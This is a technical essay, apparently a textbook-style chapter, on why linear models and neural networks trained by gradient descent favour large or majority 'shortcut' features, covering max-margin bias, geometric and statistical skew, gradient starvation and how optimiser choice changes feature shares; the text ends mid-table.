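### Linear networks with no bias towards large features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often its sign matches the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They made artificial data in which they could vary the two separately.

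Each example started as two numbers, a core value and a shortcut value. The core value had the right sign 90% of the time, and the shortcut value had the right sign at most that often. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6. Hermann and colleagues multiplied each value by its own scale and by a random direction in 100 dimensions, then added the results to make the input. They trained on 3,200 of these inputs and made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale relative to the core feature's.

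Because the two values are correlated, even the best classifier may use the shortcut. For example, if the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best linear classifier gives the core value, before scaling, about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an optimal linear classifier. They scored each model from −1 to 1 by how much more closely its decisions on a grid of 900 test points followed the shortcut than the core feature. They defined a model's bias as its score minus the optimal classifier's.

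Eight-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, often relied more on the larger feature even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and a scale 64 times the core feature's, the bias increased with depth. Linear networks with one hidden layer were "relatively unbiased", but adding ReLU or tanh units to that layer produced a bias.

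The rescaling argument predicts this result for linear networks. Although the inputs have 100 coordinates, each input is a combination of the same two directions, so they all lie in a plane. On that plane, the squared loss has a single best fit, with only two numbers to determine from 3,200 examples. For two classes, this fit has the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, which Hermann and colleagues used as their optimal classifier. A linear network trained to convergence must therefore have almost no bias by their measure, whatever the scales. Their standard run stopped after 100 passes through the data, so a small bias could remain.

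A ReLU network can also undo a rescaling by changing its first-layer weights. But it can represent many functions that fit the 3,200 examples about equally well, so which one it learns again depends on training. The random-features result shows one way training can favour large features.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar bias in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

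### The proof covers a different case from the experiment

Hermann and colleagues also prove that availability biases ReLU networks but not linear networks. The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, where a network behaves like a linear model in fixed features. It also assumes almost no spread within each class, so that the examples of one class are all nearly at a single point and those of the other class are nearly at the opposite point.

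In that limit, the core and shortcut values are perfectly correlated, and the data no longer determine the weights. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scales of the two features and μ₁ and μ₂ their class averages before scaling. According to the paper's own derivation, the linear network's output is proportional to a₁μ₁x₁ + a₂μ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the scaled values. At the class centres, feature 1 therefore has a share of

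a₁²μ₁² / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)

This is the minimum-norm sharing rule again, so the larger of two equally predictive features has the larger share.

This network is still unbiased under the theorem because the theorem's measure of bias doesn't use shares. Hermann and colleagues vary the scale of each feature slightly and calculate how much the shape of the prediction function changes, ignoring its overall size. In this limit, only one function is possible for the linear network, so the shape can't change. The network's sensitivity to each feature is therefore zero, and so is the difference between the two sensitivities.

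The approximate ReLU kernel in the proof has two functions to combine, so the shape can change. The sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, where the difference has the sign of a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂². So when two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the larger one. Simulations gave the same pattern with the exact ReLU kernel, 50 training examples and a small but nonzero spread.

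The linear theorem is correct for its own measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't show that scale has no effect on a linear model. The experiment is better evidence that scale has no effect, but only for data with a unique best fit.

### Linear networks dominated by a shortcut

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, conclude that shortcuts can dominate linear networks too. They assume the data form clusters and most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Cluster k contains a fraction π_k of the examples, and its centre lies a distance m_k from the origin. The average variance within the clusters is σ², the same in every direction.

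Their first proposition is about the speed of learning. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of centre k is σ² + π_k m_k². Gradient descent therefore learns the directions of large clusters first. The second proposition is about the trained model. With the squared loss and perpendicular centres, the size of the weight along that direction is

π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

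Take two clusters with centres at distance 1, one containing 90% of the examples and the other 10%:

| Variance within clusters, σ² | Weight for the 90% cluster | Weight for the 10% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

When the clusters are spread out, the larger one influences the fit much more. This difference almost disappears when the clusters are very tight. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise Hermann and colleagues' proof for assuming near-zero spread, since real images vary a good deal within each group. In a two-dimensional simulation with a ReLU network, changing the cluster sizes also moved the decision boundary only when the spread was not small.

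What changes in this table is how many examples carry the shortcut, not how large the shortcut is. The weights come from an unpenalised least-squares fit to unlimited data, which has a unique solution, so the rescaling argument applies. If we multiply everything along direction k by a, the centre moves to a distance of am_k and the variance within clusters along that direction becomes a²σ². The weight is then divided by a, and the contribution at the centre is still

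π_k m_k² / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

Moving the centre further out without changing the spread increases this contribution, but it also makes the cluster easier to tell apart from the noise, so the feature becomes more predictive as well as larger. Lim and colleagues point out that the weight can shrink as the centre moves out, and they restrict their claims to centres at similar distances.

The two papers are therefore consistent. Hermann and colleagues ask whether a model uses a shortcut more than the best linear classifier would. Lim and colleagues show that the best linear fit can itself depend heavily on a shortcut when most examples carry it. By Hermann and colleagues' measure, the linear network in Lim and colleagues' analysis would have essentially no bias, because linear discriminant analysis would use the shortcut just as much. The network would still make mistakes on the rare examples without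 the shortcut.

The difference affects which remedies can work. Some researchers penalize the squared size of the model's outputs to counter shortcuts, but Lim and colleagues show that under the squared loss this only divides every weight by the same factor, which leaves the relative weights unchanged. Collecting more examples in the same proportions doesn't help either, since their result already assumes unlimited data, but changing the proportions does.

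Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18, pretrained on the large image collection ImageNet, on two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background, water or land. The network correctly classified 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, so the background mattered. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people were women.

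For each data set, a "shortcut label" assigns each group of test images the network's majority prediction for that group. In Waterbirds, this label counts only waterbirds on water as waterbirds. The network's predictions matched the shortcut label on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%. The figures for CelebA were 95.3% and 95.1%. Because the shortcut label came from the network's predictions, its slightly better match is weak evidence that shortcuts dominate.

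They also scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each labelling matched the directions that the network learns fastest. The shortcut labels scored 0.015 to 0.026 higher on average across the two data sets and three loss functions. For Waterbirds with the cross-entropy loss, though, the reported spread over five runs was 0.045, three times the average difference.

Two of their experiments changed the size of a feature. In one, they made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller to strengthen the shortcut, but they also switched to a network without prior training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the other, they added a patch to the corner of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, and the patch's score rose. The score reflects how quickly a network can learn the patch, not how much the network's final output depends on it, so the increase doesn't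 show whether a larger patch displaces the digit.

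## What changes when the model is a classifier?

A classifier only has to put each training example on the right side of a boundary, whereas a regression model has to match every label exactly. With the usual logistic loss, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the separating classifier of smallest norm. This classifier still relies mostly on features with a large scale. But each example rules out far fewer settings of the weights than in regression, so a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when it has more examples than weights and another feature determines every label.

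### Why the weights grow without limit

Let the two classes have the labels 1 and −1, and let the model predict whichever class matches the sign of its output, wᵀx. The margin of a case is its label times the output, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is the average of

log(1 + e^(−margin))

over the training cases. It is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.00005 at 10. It always falls as the margin grows, but never reaches zero.

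Training data are linearly separable if some weights v give every case a positive margin. This always holds when there are more weights than cases and the inputs are linearly independent, because some weights then fit the labels exactly. Doubling v doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that gradient descent can't get stuck at finite weights either. From any weights, a small move in the direction of v raises every margin, which lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough step size always brings the slope towards zero, so the weights and all the margins must grow without limit.

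Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of any output, so the predicted classes depend only on the direction of the weight vector. This direction can converge even though the vector's length does not.

### The direction approaches the max-margin solution

As with the squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the weights. For a case with a large margin, that multiple is roughly proportional to e^(−margin), so a case with a margin of 20 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of a case with a margin of 10. As the weights grow, the cases closest to the boundary, called support vectors, come to account for almost all of each update.

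If the direction settles down, it must then be a combination of support vectors. Rescale the weights so that the smallest margin is 1, and call the result ŵ. With xᵢ now standing for the input of training case i and yᵢ for its label,

ŵ = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ

where no αᵢ is negative, and αᵢ is zero unless case i has a margin of exactly 1. These conditions make ŵ the solution of a minimum-norm problem:

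minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every training case

To see why, take any other weights v that give every case a margin of at least 1. Then ŵᵀv is at least α₁ + … + αₙ, and ŵᵀŵ is exactly that sum. So ŵᵀv ≥ ‖ŵ‖², which requires v to be at least as long as ŵ. A case's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, so the shortest weights with margins of at least 1 also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest case.

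The constraints are the only difference from the regression problem. If we replaced each "≥ 1" with "= 1", the solution would be the minimum-norm fit to labels of 1 and −1. The two solutions are the same when every case is a support vector. This happens, for example, when the data have many small directions, which make the training inputs nearly perpendicular to each other.

If the single training case is (3, 1) with label 1, the max-margin solution is (0.3, 0.1), so the features' shares are 90% and 10%, as before. The sharing rule also holds for scaled copies of one signal, because every training input is still a multiple of the vector of scales.

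Soudry and colleagues prove that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

and that the remainder stays bounded for almost every data set. The logarithm appears because the smallest margin grows at a rate proportional to e^(−margin). The result holds for any starting weights and any step size below a limit, and the proof also covers other losses whose tails shrink exponentially.

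### A very slow limit

The remainder stays about the same size while ŵ log t grows, so the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

The starting point's influence fades as training continues, but it can take a very long time to become negligible. Suppose training on (3, 1) with label 1 starts from the weights (0, 4) and uses a step size of 0.1. The second feature's share of the output falls from 100% to about 62% after 1,000 steps, 36% after a million and 23% after a trillion, approaching 10% in the limit.

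Soudry and colleagues use the slow convergence to explain why training a classifier for longer can help after the training loss is already tiny. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 images:

| Passes through the data | Norm of the last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
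| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. This happens because growing weights make the model more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A rising validation loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training, and Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error instead. The table is weaker evidence that the margin keeps improving predictions, because nearly all of the drop in validation error came before the training error reached zero.

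### A shortcut that the max-margin solution ignores

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a data set where the max-margin solution does not use a shortcut that predicts most of the labels. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature is B times the label in a fraction p of the cases and −B times the label in the rest, so there are only four distinct points.

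If the core weight is w_c and the spurious weight is w_s, the two kinds of case require

w_c + Bw_s ≥ 1 and w_c − Bw_s ≥ 1

Any nonzero w_s lowers the margin either on the cases where the shortcut is right or on the exceptions, so w_c has to be larger to compensate. The minimum-norm solution is therefore w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, even if the shortcut is right in 99.9% of cases and has a hundred times the scale of the core feature. The number of cases of each kind doesn't matter, as long as there is at least one exception.

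Real classifiers do use shortcuts in similar tasks, such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues looked for what is missing from the four-point example. They kept the core feature fully predictive and independent of the shortcut within each class, which rules out the simpler explanation that the shortcut adds information. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

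### Geometric skew

In the four-point data, the exceptions are as hard to classify by the core feature as all the other cases. Suppose instead that the core value is 1 in the majority, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and 5 in the exceptions, with the signs reversed for the other class. With B = 2, the constraints become

w_c + 2w_s ≥ 1 and 5w_c − 2w_s ≥ 1

The max-margin solution is now (1/3, 1/3). The core feature alone could still separate the classes, but its weight would have to be 1, which gives a squared norm of 1 instead of 2/9. On a new case with a core value of 1 and a shortcut value of −2, the output is −1/3, so the model misclassifies it.

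The general argument compares two norms. W_all is the smallest norm a classifier needs to give every training case a margin of at least 1 using only the core features. W_min is the smallest norm it needs to do the same for the exceptions only. A geometric skew exists when W_min is much smaller than W_all.

One way to classify everything is to set the spurious weight to 1/B, which gives the majority a margin of 1. This lowers the exceptions' margins by 1, so the core features must give them a margin of 2, at a norm of 2W_min. The squared norm is then 1/B² + 4W_min², provided that the core weights that fit the exceptions don't hurt the majority. The max-margin solution can't be longer than this. But if the shortcut contributes only Bw_s, the core features must supply the other 1 − Bw_s for the majority, which takes nearly as large a norm as doing so for every case. Following this argument,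 Nagarajan and colleagues prove, when the skew is large enough, that

Bw_s ≥ 1 − √(1/B² + 4W_min²) / W_all

There is also an upper bound. The exceptions need a core margin of 1 + Bw_s, which takes a norm of at least (1 + Bw_s)W_min. The whole solution can't be longer than W_all, since the core-only classifier is always available. Therefore

Bw_s ≤ W_all/W_min − 1

In the example, W_all is 1 and W_min is 1/5, so the lower bound is 0.36 and the upper bound is 4. The actual value is 0.67. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole data set, the upper bound is zero and the model doesn't use the shortcut.

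Nagarajan and colleagues found that W_all grows with the number of training examples, for handwritten digits and for CIFAR10 images passed through a layer of random features. They take this growth as given and suggest only that larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases. Because W_all grows this way, a small group of exceptions tends to have a small W_min.

Another test of the idea used a table of data about obesity, with 20 features such as height, weight and habits. The training set, drawn from this table, had 581 people for whom using public transport matched the label and 10 for whom it contradicted the label. A max-margin classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of the test cases where transport matched the label, but only 57.2% of those where it didn't. Yet the weight on transport was only 0.12 of the norm of all the weights, compared with 0.008 after training on the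 original data. In a classifier, a feature with a modest weight can decide many cases, because it only has to move them across the boundary.

### Statistical skew

Even when the max-margin solution ignores a shortcut, a model that stops training after a finite time may not. In the four-point data with B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training exactly for very small steps and the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which is close to the logistic loss at large margins. After training time t,

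core weight = ½ [log(1 + 2pt) + log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

spurious weight = ½ [log(1 + 2pt) − log(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight falls very slowly:

| Training time | Loss, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.9 | Ratio, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

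Early in training, every case has about the same influence, so the majority pushes the spurious weight up. Later, the gradients are too small to undo this. The spurious weight never falls but rises towards ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the core weight outgrows it. For other data sets without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's also shrinks like 1/log t, with an upper bound proportional to log(p/(1 − p)).

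The squared loss corrects the same early error exponentially fast. With p = 0.9, its ratio is 0.64 at time 1, 0.07 at time 10 and about a billionth at time 100. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in *Bias in Motion*, where they trained a linear classifier with the squared loss on a fresh example at every step. In one of their simulations, the shortcut classified 90% of cases correctly, and the weights first lined up almost perfectly with it, then turned towards the correct rule. The turn took about 160 times as long as learning the shortcut, according to the paper's formulas.

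The 200 cases used earlier to show a model dropping a feature are an instance of the four-point data. The first feature is a shortcut of scale 3 that is right in 99% of cases. With the squared loss, its share on the typical case fell to 2% after 1,000 steps. If we train on the signs of the labels with the exponential loss and the same step size, its share is still about 43% after 1,000 steps and 19% after a million.

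None of these models misclassifies any of the four points, because the ratio is always below 1 when B = 1. Errors can occur if the shortcut becomes larger when the model is used. For example, at time 1,000 in the table, with p = 0.9, a shortcut that has the wrong sign and is six times its usual size outweighs the core feature.

To isolate statistical skew in a neural network, Nagarajan and colleagues used the fact that copying a training case doesn't change the max-margin solution. They made a balanced set of 60,000 images by taking 30,000 handwritten digits and making two versions of each, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. For a second training set, they added copies of the images with the agreeing shortcut until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Both sets contain the same distinct images, so neither has a geometric skew.

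The network trained on the set with the extra copies was less accurate when the shortcut's scale or its correlation with the label changed. The same happened in a version of the experiment with CIFAR10 images and a ResNet. But in that version, even the network trained on balanced data was somewhat sensitive to the shortcut, which suggests that neither skew accounts for everything a neural network does.

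### More examples than weights, and still a shortcut

*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a linear classifier favours a shortcut over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Each input has 300 features: a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut with values 10 and −10 that agrees with the label in 90% of training cases, and many noise features, each with a variance of 1. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and the classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% of cases right.

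The model was right on about 90% of test cases where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. Because the noise features contribute a random, normally distributed amount to each new case, these two accuracies imply that the shortcut's contribution was about 2.4 times the core feature's. The model had fitted the training cases where the shortcut disagreed with the label by using their noise, which doesn't help with new cases of that kind.

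This model has 300 weights and 1,000 training examples. With the squared loss, such data would determine the weights. The unique best fit would use only the core feature because, as Puli and colleagues prove, any linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must do so here. The logistic loss doesn't require equal margins, so each example imposes an inequality instead of an equation, and 1,000 inequalities can allow many directions for the weight vector.

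A rough calculation shows when the shortcut gives a shorter solution. Suppose there are 20,000 examples, 10,000 noise features, a shortcut of scale 10 and 10 exceptions. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. Using the shortcut requires a weight of 0.1, for a squared norm of 0.01. Each exception then has a margin of −1, so the noise features must add 2 to it. The squared length of an example's noise is about 10,000, so fitting each exception adds about 4/10,000 to the squared norm, or 0.004 in total. The shortcut solution therefore has a squared norm of about 0.014, plus a little extra because fitting the exceptions slightly disturbs the other examples.

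The best solution mixes the two features. Let the shortcut supply a fraction q of the majority's margin and the core feature the rest. With k exceptions and noise of squared length S, the squared norm is approximately

(1 − q)² + q²/B² + 4kq²/S

which is smallest at

q = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/S)

In the example, q is about 1% for a shortcut of scale 0.1, 50% for a scale of 1 and 99% for a scale of 10. With no exceptions, the formula reduces to the sharing rule for exact copies. As S shrinks to zero, q does too, which gives the four-point result. With noise features, the sharing rule also applies to a shortcut that isn't an exact copy, because the model can fit the few exceptions separately with almost no increase in its norm.

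The theorem of Puli and colleagues makes this precise. For n examples, k exceptions and d features, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature to the max-margin solution, with high probability, if n is large enough, k is less than n/10 and

d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The condition on d ensures that fitting the exceptions with noise doesn't disturb the other cases too much. The condition on B makes using the shortcut cheap. Under these conditions, the classifier is wrong at least half the time on new cases where the shortcut disagrees with the label. Nothing in them requires d to be larger than n, so the result also covers models with fewer weights than examples, as long as there are few enough exceptions.

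The theorem may not cover the experiment. With 1,000 examples and about 100 exceptions, k log(3n) is about 800, but there are only 300 features, so the condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.4. Fitting 100 exceptions with 298 noise features also considerably changes the model's outputs on the other 900 examples. The max-margin solution may therefore use the core feature more than the trained model did, and slow convergence may explain part of the failure.

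### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study what happens as models grow. They divide the data into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and measure the highest error in any group. During training, they upweight the small groups so that each group counts equally in the loss.

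On CelebA and Waterbirds, the two sets of photographs from the previous section, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error:

| Data | Best worst-group test error of a small model | Worst-group test error with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | more than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models didn't fit all their training data. A small model that relied on the shortcut would get many of the upweighted minority cases wrong, so the training loss pushes it towards the core feature. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the minority cases, fitting each one through details that don't help with any other case. Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models learn whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples.

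Sagawa et al. show why a minimum-norm classifier can favour a spurious feature, using a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. Unlike in the work of Nagarajan and of Puli, the core feature is noisy, and it predicts the label less reliably than the spurious feature indicates the example's group. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, so its squared norm grows with the size of the training set. When the minority is small enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

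The theorem covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example. If the core feature's noise has variance 1, the core feature alone has the wrong sign in about 16% of cases, while the minority makes up at most 0.05% of the data. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. With no noise features, unlimited data and upweighting, the error in that group is below one quarter.

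In simulations, a milder imbalance, with 90% of the examples in the majority, had the same effect. Larger models had the lowest worst-group error when the groups were equal in size or when the spurious features contained no signal, so model size alone does not cause high worst-group error.

### Upweighting and subsampling

Upweighting the minority did not protect the large models, because it doesn't change the max-margin solution. At large margins, multiplying a case's loss by 10 is equivalent to lowering its margin by ln 10, or about 2.3. That shift matters early in training but stops mattering once the margins are much larger than 2.3. A tenfold surplus of majority cases also amounts to a shift of 2.3, so upweighting can cancel a statistical skew but not a geometric one.

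Subsampling, which discards majority cases until all groups are the same size, changes the max-margin solution. With fewer majority cases to memorise, using the shortcut no longer reduces the norm much. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA training data and trained a large model on it. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained with upweighting on all the data. The average errors were nearly the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

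### Gradient starvation

The accounts so far mostly compare finished solutions, whereas gradient starvation describes how learning one feature can hold back another during training. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for cases where the most frequent features in a data set prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones.

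The logistic loss multiplies each case's influence on the weights by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a shortcut has given most cases a large margin, those cases hardly affect the weights, including the weights of features the model has not yet learned. Because this factor depends on the model's whole output, learning along one principal direction affects learning along the others, whereas with the squared loss gradient descent learns each direction independently.

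In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the effect for networks in the kernel regime. They split the data into orthogonal directions, or features, each with a strength (its singular value), and measure the trained model's response to each. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the response to the second. They prove this happens with two weakly coupled features of unequal strength when the loss includes a small ridge penalty.

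The theorem describes the optimum of the penalised loss, so it doesn't depend on which feature the model learns first. It shows that a stronger feature can reduce the final model's use of a weaker one, which is close to the minimum-norm sharing rule. Vanishing gradients may explain how training reaches this optimum, but the theorem doesn't test that explanation.

The simplest experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues used two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents apart just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although the line passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, adding weight decay and switching to the Adam optimiser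 did not bring back the curved boundary.

The larger experiments on gradient starvation are harder to interpret. In one, a network trained to classify coloured digits by shape reached 91.1% accuracy in training but 23.7% on test images where the colours were mostly reversed. But 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time, while colour matched it 80% or 90% of the time. Even the best classifier for the training data would therefore follow colour when the two disagreed, with or without starvation.

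Starvation, like learning high-variance directions first, can limit overfitting when the features learned first are reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors, so it gets no further training signal to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need.

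### One comparison of norms, several causes

Geometric skew, Puli and colleagues' theorem and Sagawa and colleagues' theorem all rest on the same comparison. In each, using the shortcut for most cases and dealing with the exceptions separately takes a smaller norm than using the core feature for everything. They differ in what makes the core feature expensive:

| Account | Does the core feature determine the label? | Why the model uses the shortcut | Does unlimited training remove the effect? |
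|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Yes | The exceptions are easier to fit than the whole data set | No |
| Statistical skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Yes | The majority dominates the early steps | Yes, but only like 1/log t |
| Large-scale shortcut (Puli and colleagues) | Yes | The shortcut needs a small weight, and noise can fit the exceptions | No |
| Less memorisation (Sagawa and colleagues) | No, it is noisy | The core feature leaves more cases to memorise | No |
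| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Not required | A stronger feature lowers the response to a weaker one | No, in the theorem with a ridge penalty |

Only Puli and colleagues' account and gradient starvation depend on feature scale. In Sagawa and colleagues' account, the shortcut and the core feature have the same average size, and the shortcut has an advantage because it is less noisy and has few exceptions. Rescaling the features would therefore not remove every shortcut that a max-margin classifier uses.

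The papers also disagree about the role of model size. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the failure to having far more weights than examples, while Puli and colleagues show that a classifier can fail in the same way with fewer weights than examples. Both results depend on having enough noise features to fit the exceptions without disturbing the other cases. Adding weights often provides these features, but a model with fewer weights than examples can also have enough of them.

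Puli and colleagues raise two objections to the other accounts. First, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the shortcut is positive, but a positive weight need not cause any errors. Puli and colleagues give an example with a positive weight and perfect test accuracy. Second, they show that their own linear data violate an assumption behind the gradient-starvation theorem, yet the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from the theorem still works on those data. Puli and colleagues credit this to more equal margins, so the penalty's success doesn't by itself show which explanation is right.

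## Do other optimisers and parameterisations ignore different features?

Gradient descent favours large features because its steps lead to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Other optimisers lead to fits that are small in other norms, and the contribution of each feature to the predictions can be quite different in these fits. Sign descent and Adam tend to use small features more than gradient descent does, while methods that produce sparse weights can give small features no weight at all. Reparameterising the same linear model, or training it with very large steps, also changes how much each feature contributes.

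### Four ways to fit one example

The earlier example has a single training case, with feature values 3 and 1 and label 10. Every gradient is a multiple of (3, 1), so algorithms differ only in how they turn the gradient into a step.

Gradient descent ends at the weights (3, 1), as before. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes both weights by the same amount. If its steps shrink enough for it to converge, it ends at (2.5, 2.5). This fit has the smallest possible largest weight, because if both weights were below 2.5, the output would be below 10.

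At each step, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, which here is always the first weight. It ends at (10/3, 0), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. A unit of weight adds at most 3 to the output, so the absolute weights must sum to at least 10/3 to give an output of 10.

Suppose we divide each gradient entry by its feature's squared value (9 or 1), which stands in for the feature's variance. The weights then move along (1/3, 1) and end at (5/3, 5), where each feature contributes 5. This fit minimises 9w₁² + w₂², the sum of the squared contributions.

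| Algorithm, starting from zero | What the fit minimises | Weights | Shares | Output if the large feature reverses | Output if the small feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sum of squared weights | (3, 1) | 90% and 10% | −8 | 8 |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight | (2.5, 2.5) | 75% and 25% | −5 | 5 |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (3.33, 0) | 100% and 0% | −10 | 10 |
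| Gradient divided by variance | Sum of squared contributions | (1.67, 5) | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |

If a feature reverses but the correct output is still 10, sign descent does better than gradient descent when the large feature reverses and worse when the small one does.

The calculation extends to any number of copies of one signal. The fit with the smallest p-norm is the one where moving a little of the output from one feature to another saves nothing. That makes |wᵢ|^(p−1) proportional to the scale aᵢ, so

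share of feature i = aᵢ^q / (a₁^q + … + a_d^q), where q = p/(p − 1)

The exponent q is 2 for the Euclidean norm and 1 for the maximum norm, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Matching one feature of scale 3 takes nine copies of a feature of scale 1 under gradient descent and three under sign descent. No number of copies is enough under coordinate descent.

Sign descent's solution also depends on which measurements we use as features. If we describe the same example by the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2, the values become 2.83 and 1.41. Sign descent gives both a weight of 2.36. The second original feature then cancels out of the output, leaving 3.33 times the first. Sign descent therefore ignores a feature that supplied a quarter of its output before we rotated the axes. Gradient descent gives the same predictions with either set of features.

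### Dividing by the variance

Dividing the gradient by variances is an example of preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step. Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, show that with a fixed, positive definite P and weights that start at zero, training ends at

w = P Xᵀ(X P Xᵀ)⁻¹ y

Gradient descent preconditioned by a fixed positive definite matrix P, started from zero, converges to the exact fit with the smallest value of wᵀP⁻¹w. The span argument still applies, but the weights now stay in the span of the training inputs multiplied by P. If P is diagonal, preconditioning is equivalent to multiplying each feature by the square root of its diagonal entry in P and then running ordinary gradient descent.

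A preconditioner that uses the whole sample covariance matrix, not just its diagonal, doesn't change the fit. In the example, XᵀX has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Multiplying (3, 1) by the inverse of XᵀX + λI gives (3, 1)/(10 + λ), which points in the same direction, so the shares stay at 90% and 10%. For the same reason, full-matrix versions of Adam and AdaGrad end at the minimum-norm solution, as Vaswani and colleagues find. The versions people normally use keep only the diagonal to save computation, and dropping the other entries moves the weights out of the span.

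Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, study what happens if we know the covariance matrix Σ over all possible cases and use its inverse as P. This does change the fit. It gives every direction the same effective variance, so all of them have the same learnability, n/d. We can apply this to the earlier example with 10 training cases, five directions of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 0.1:

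| | Ordinary gradient descent | Preconditioned with Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability of a large direction | 0.86 | 0.095 |
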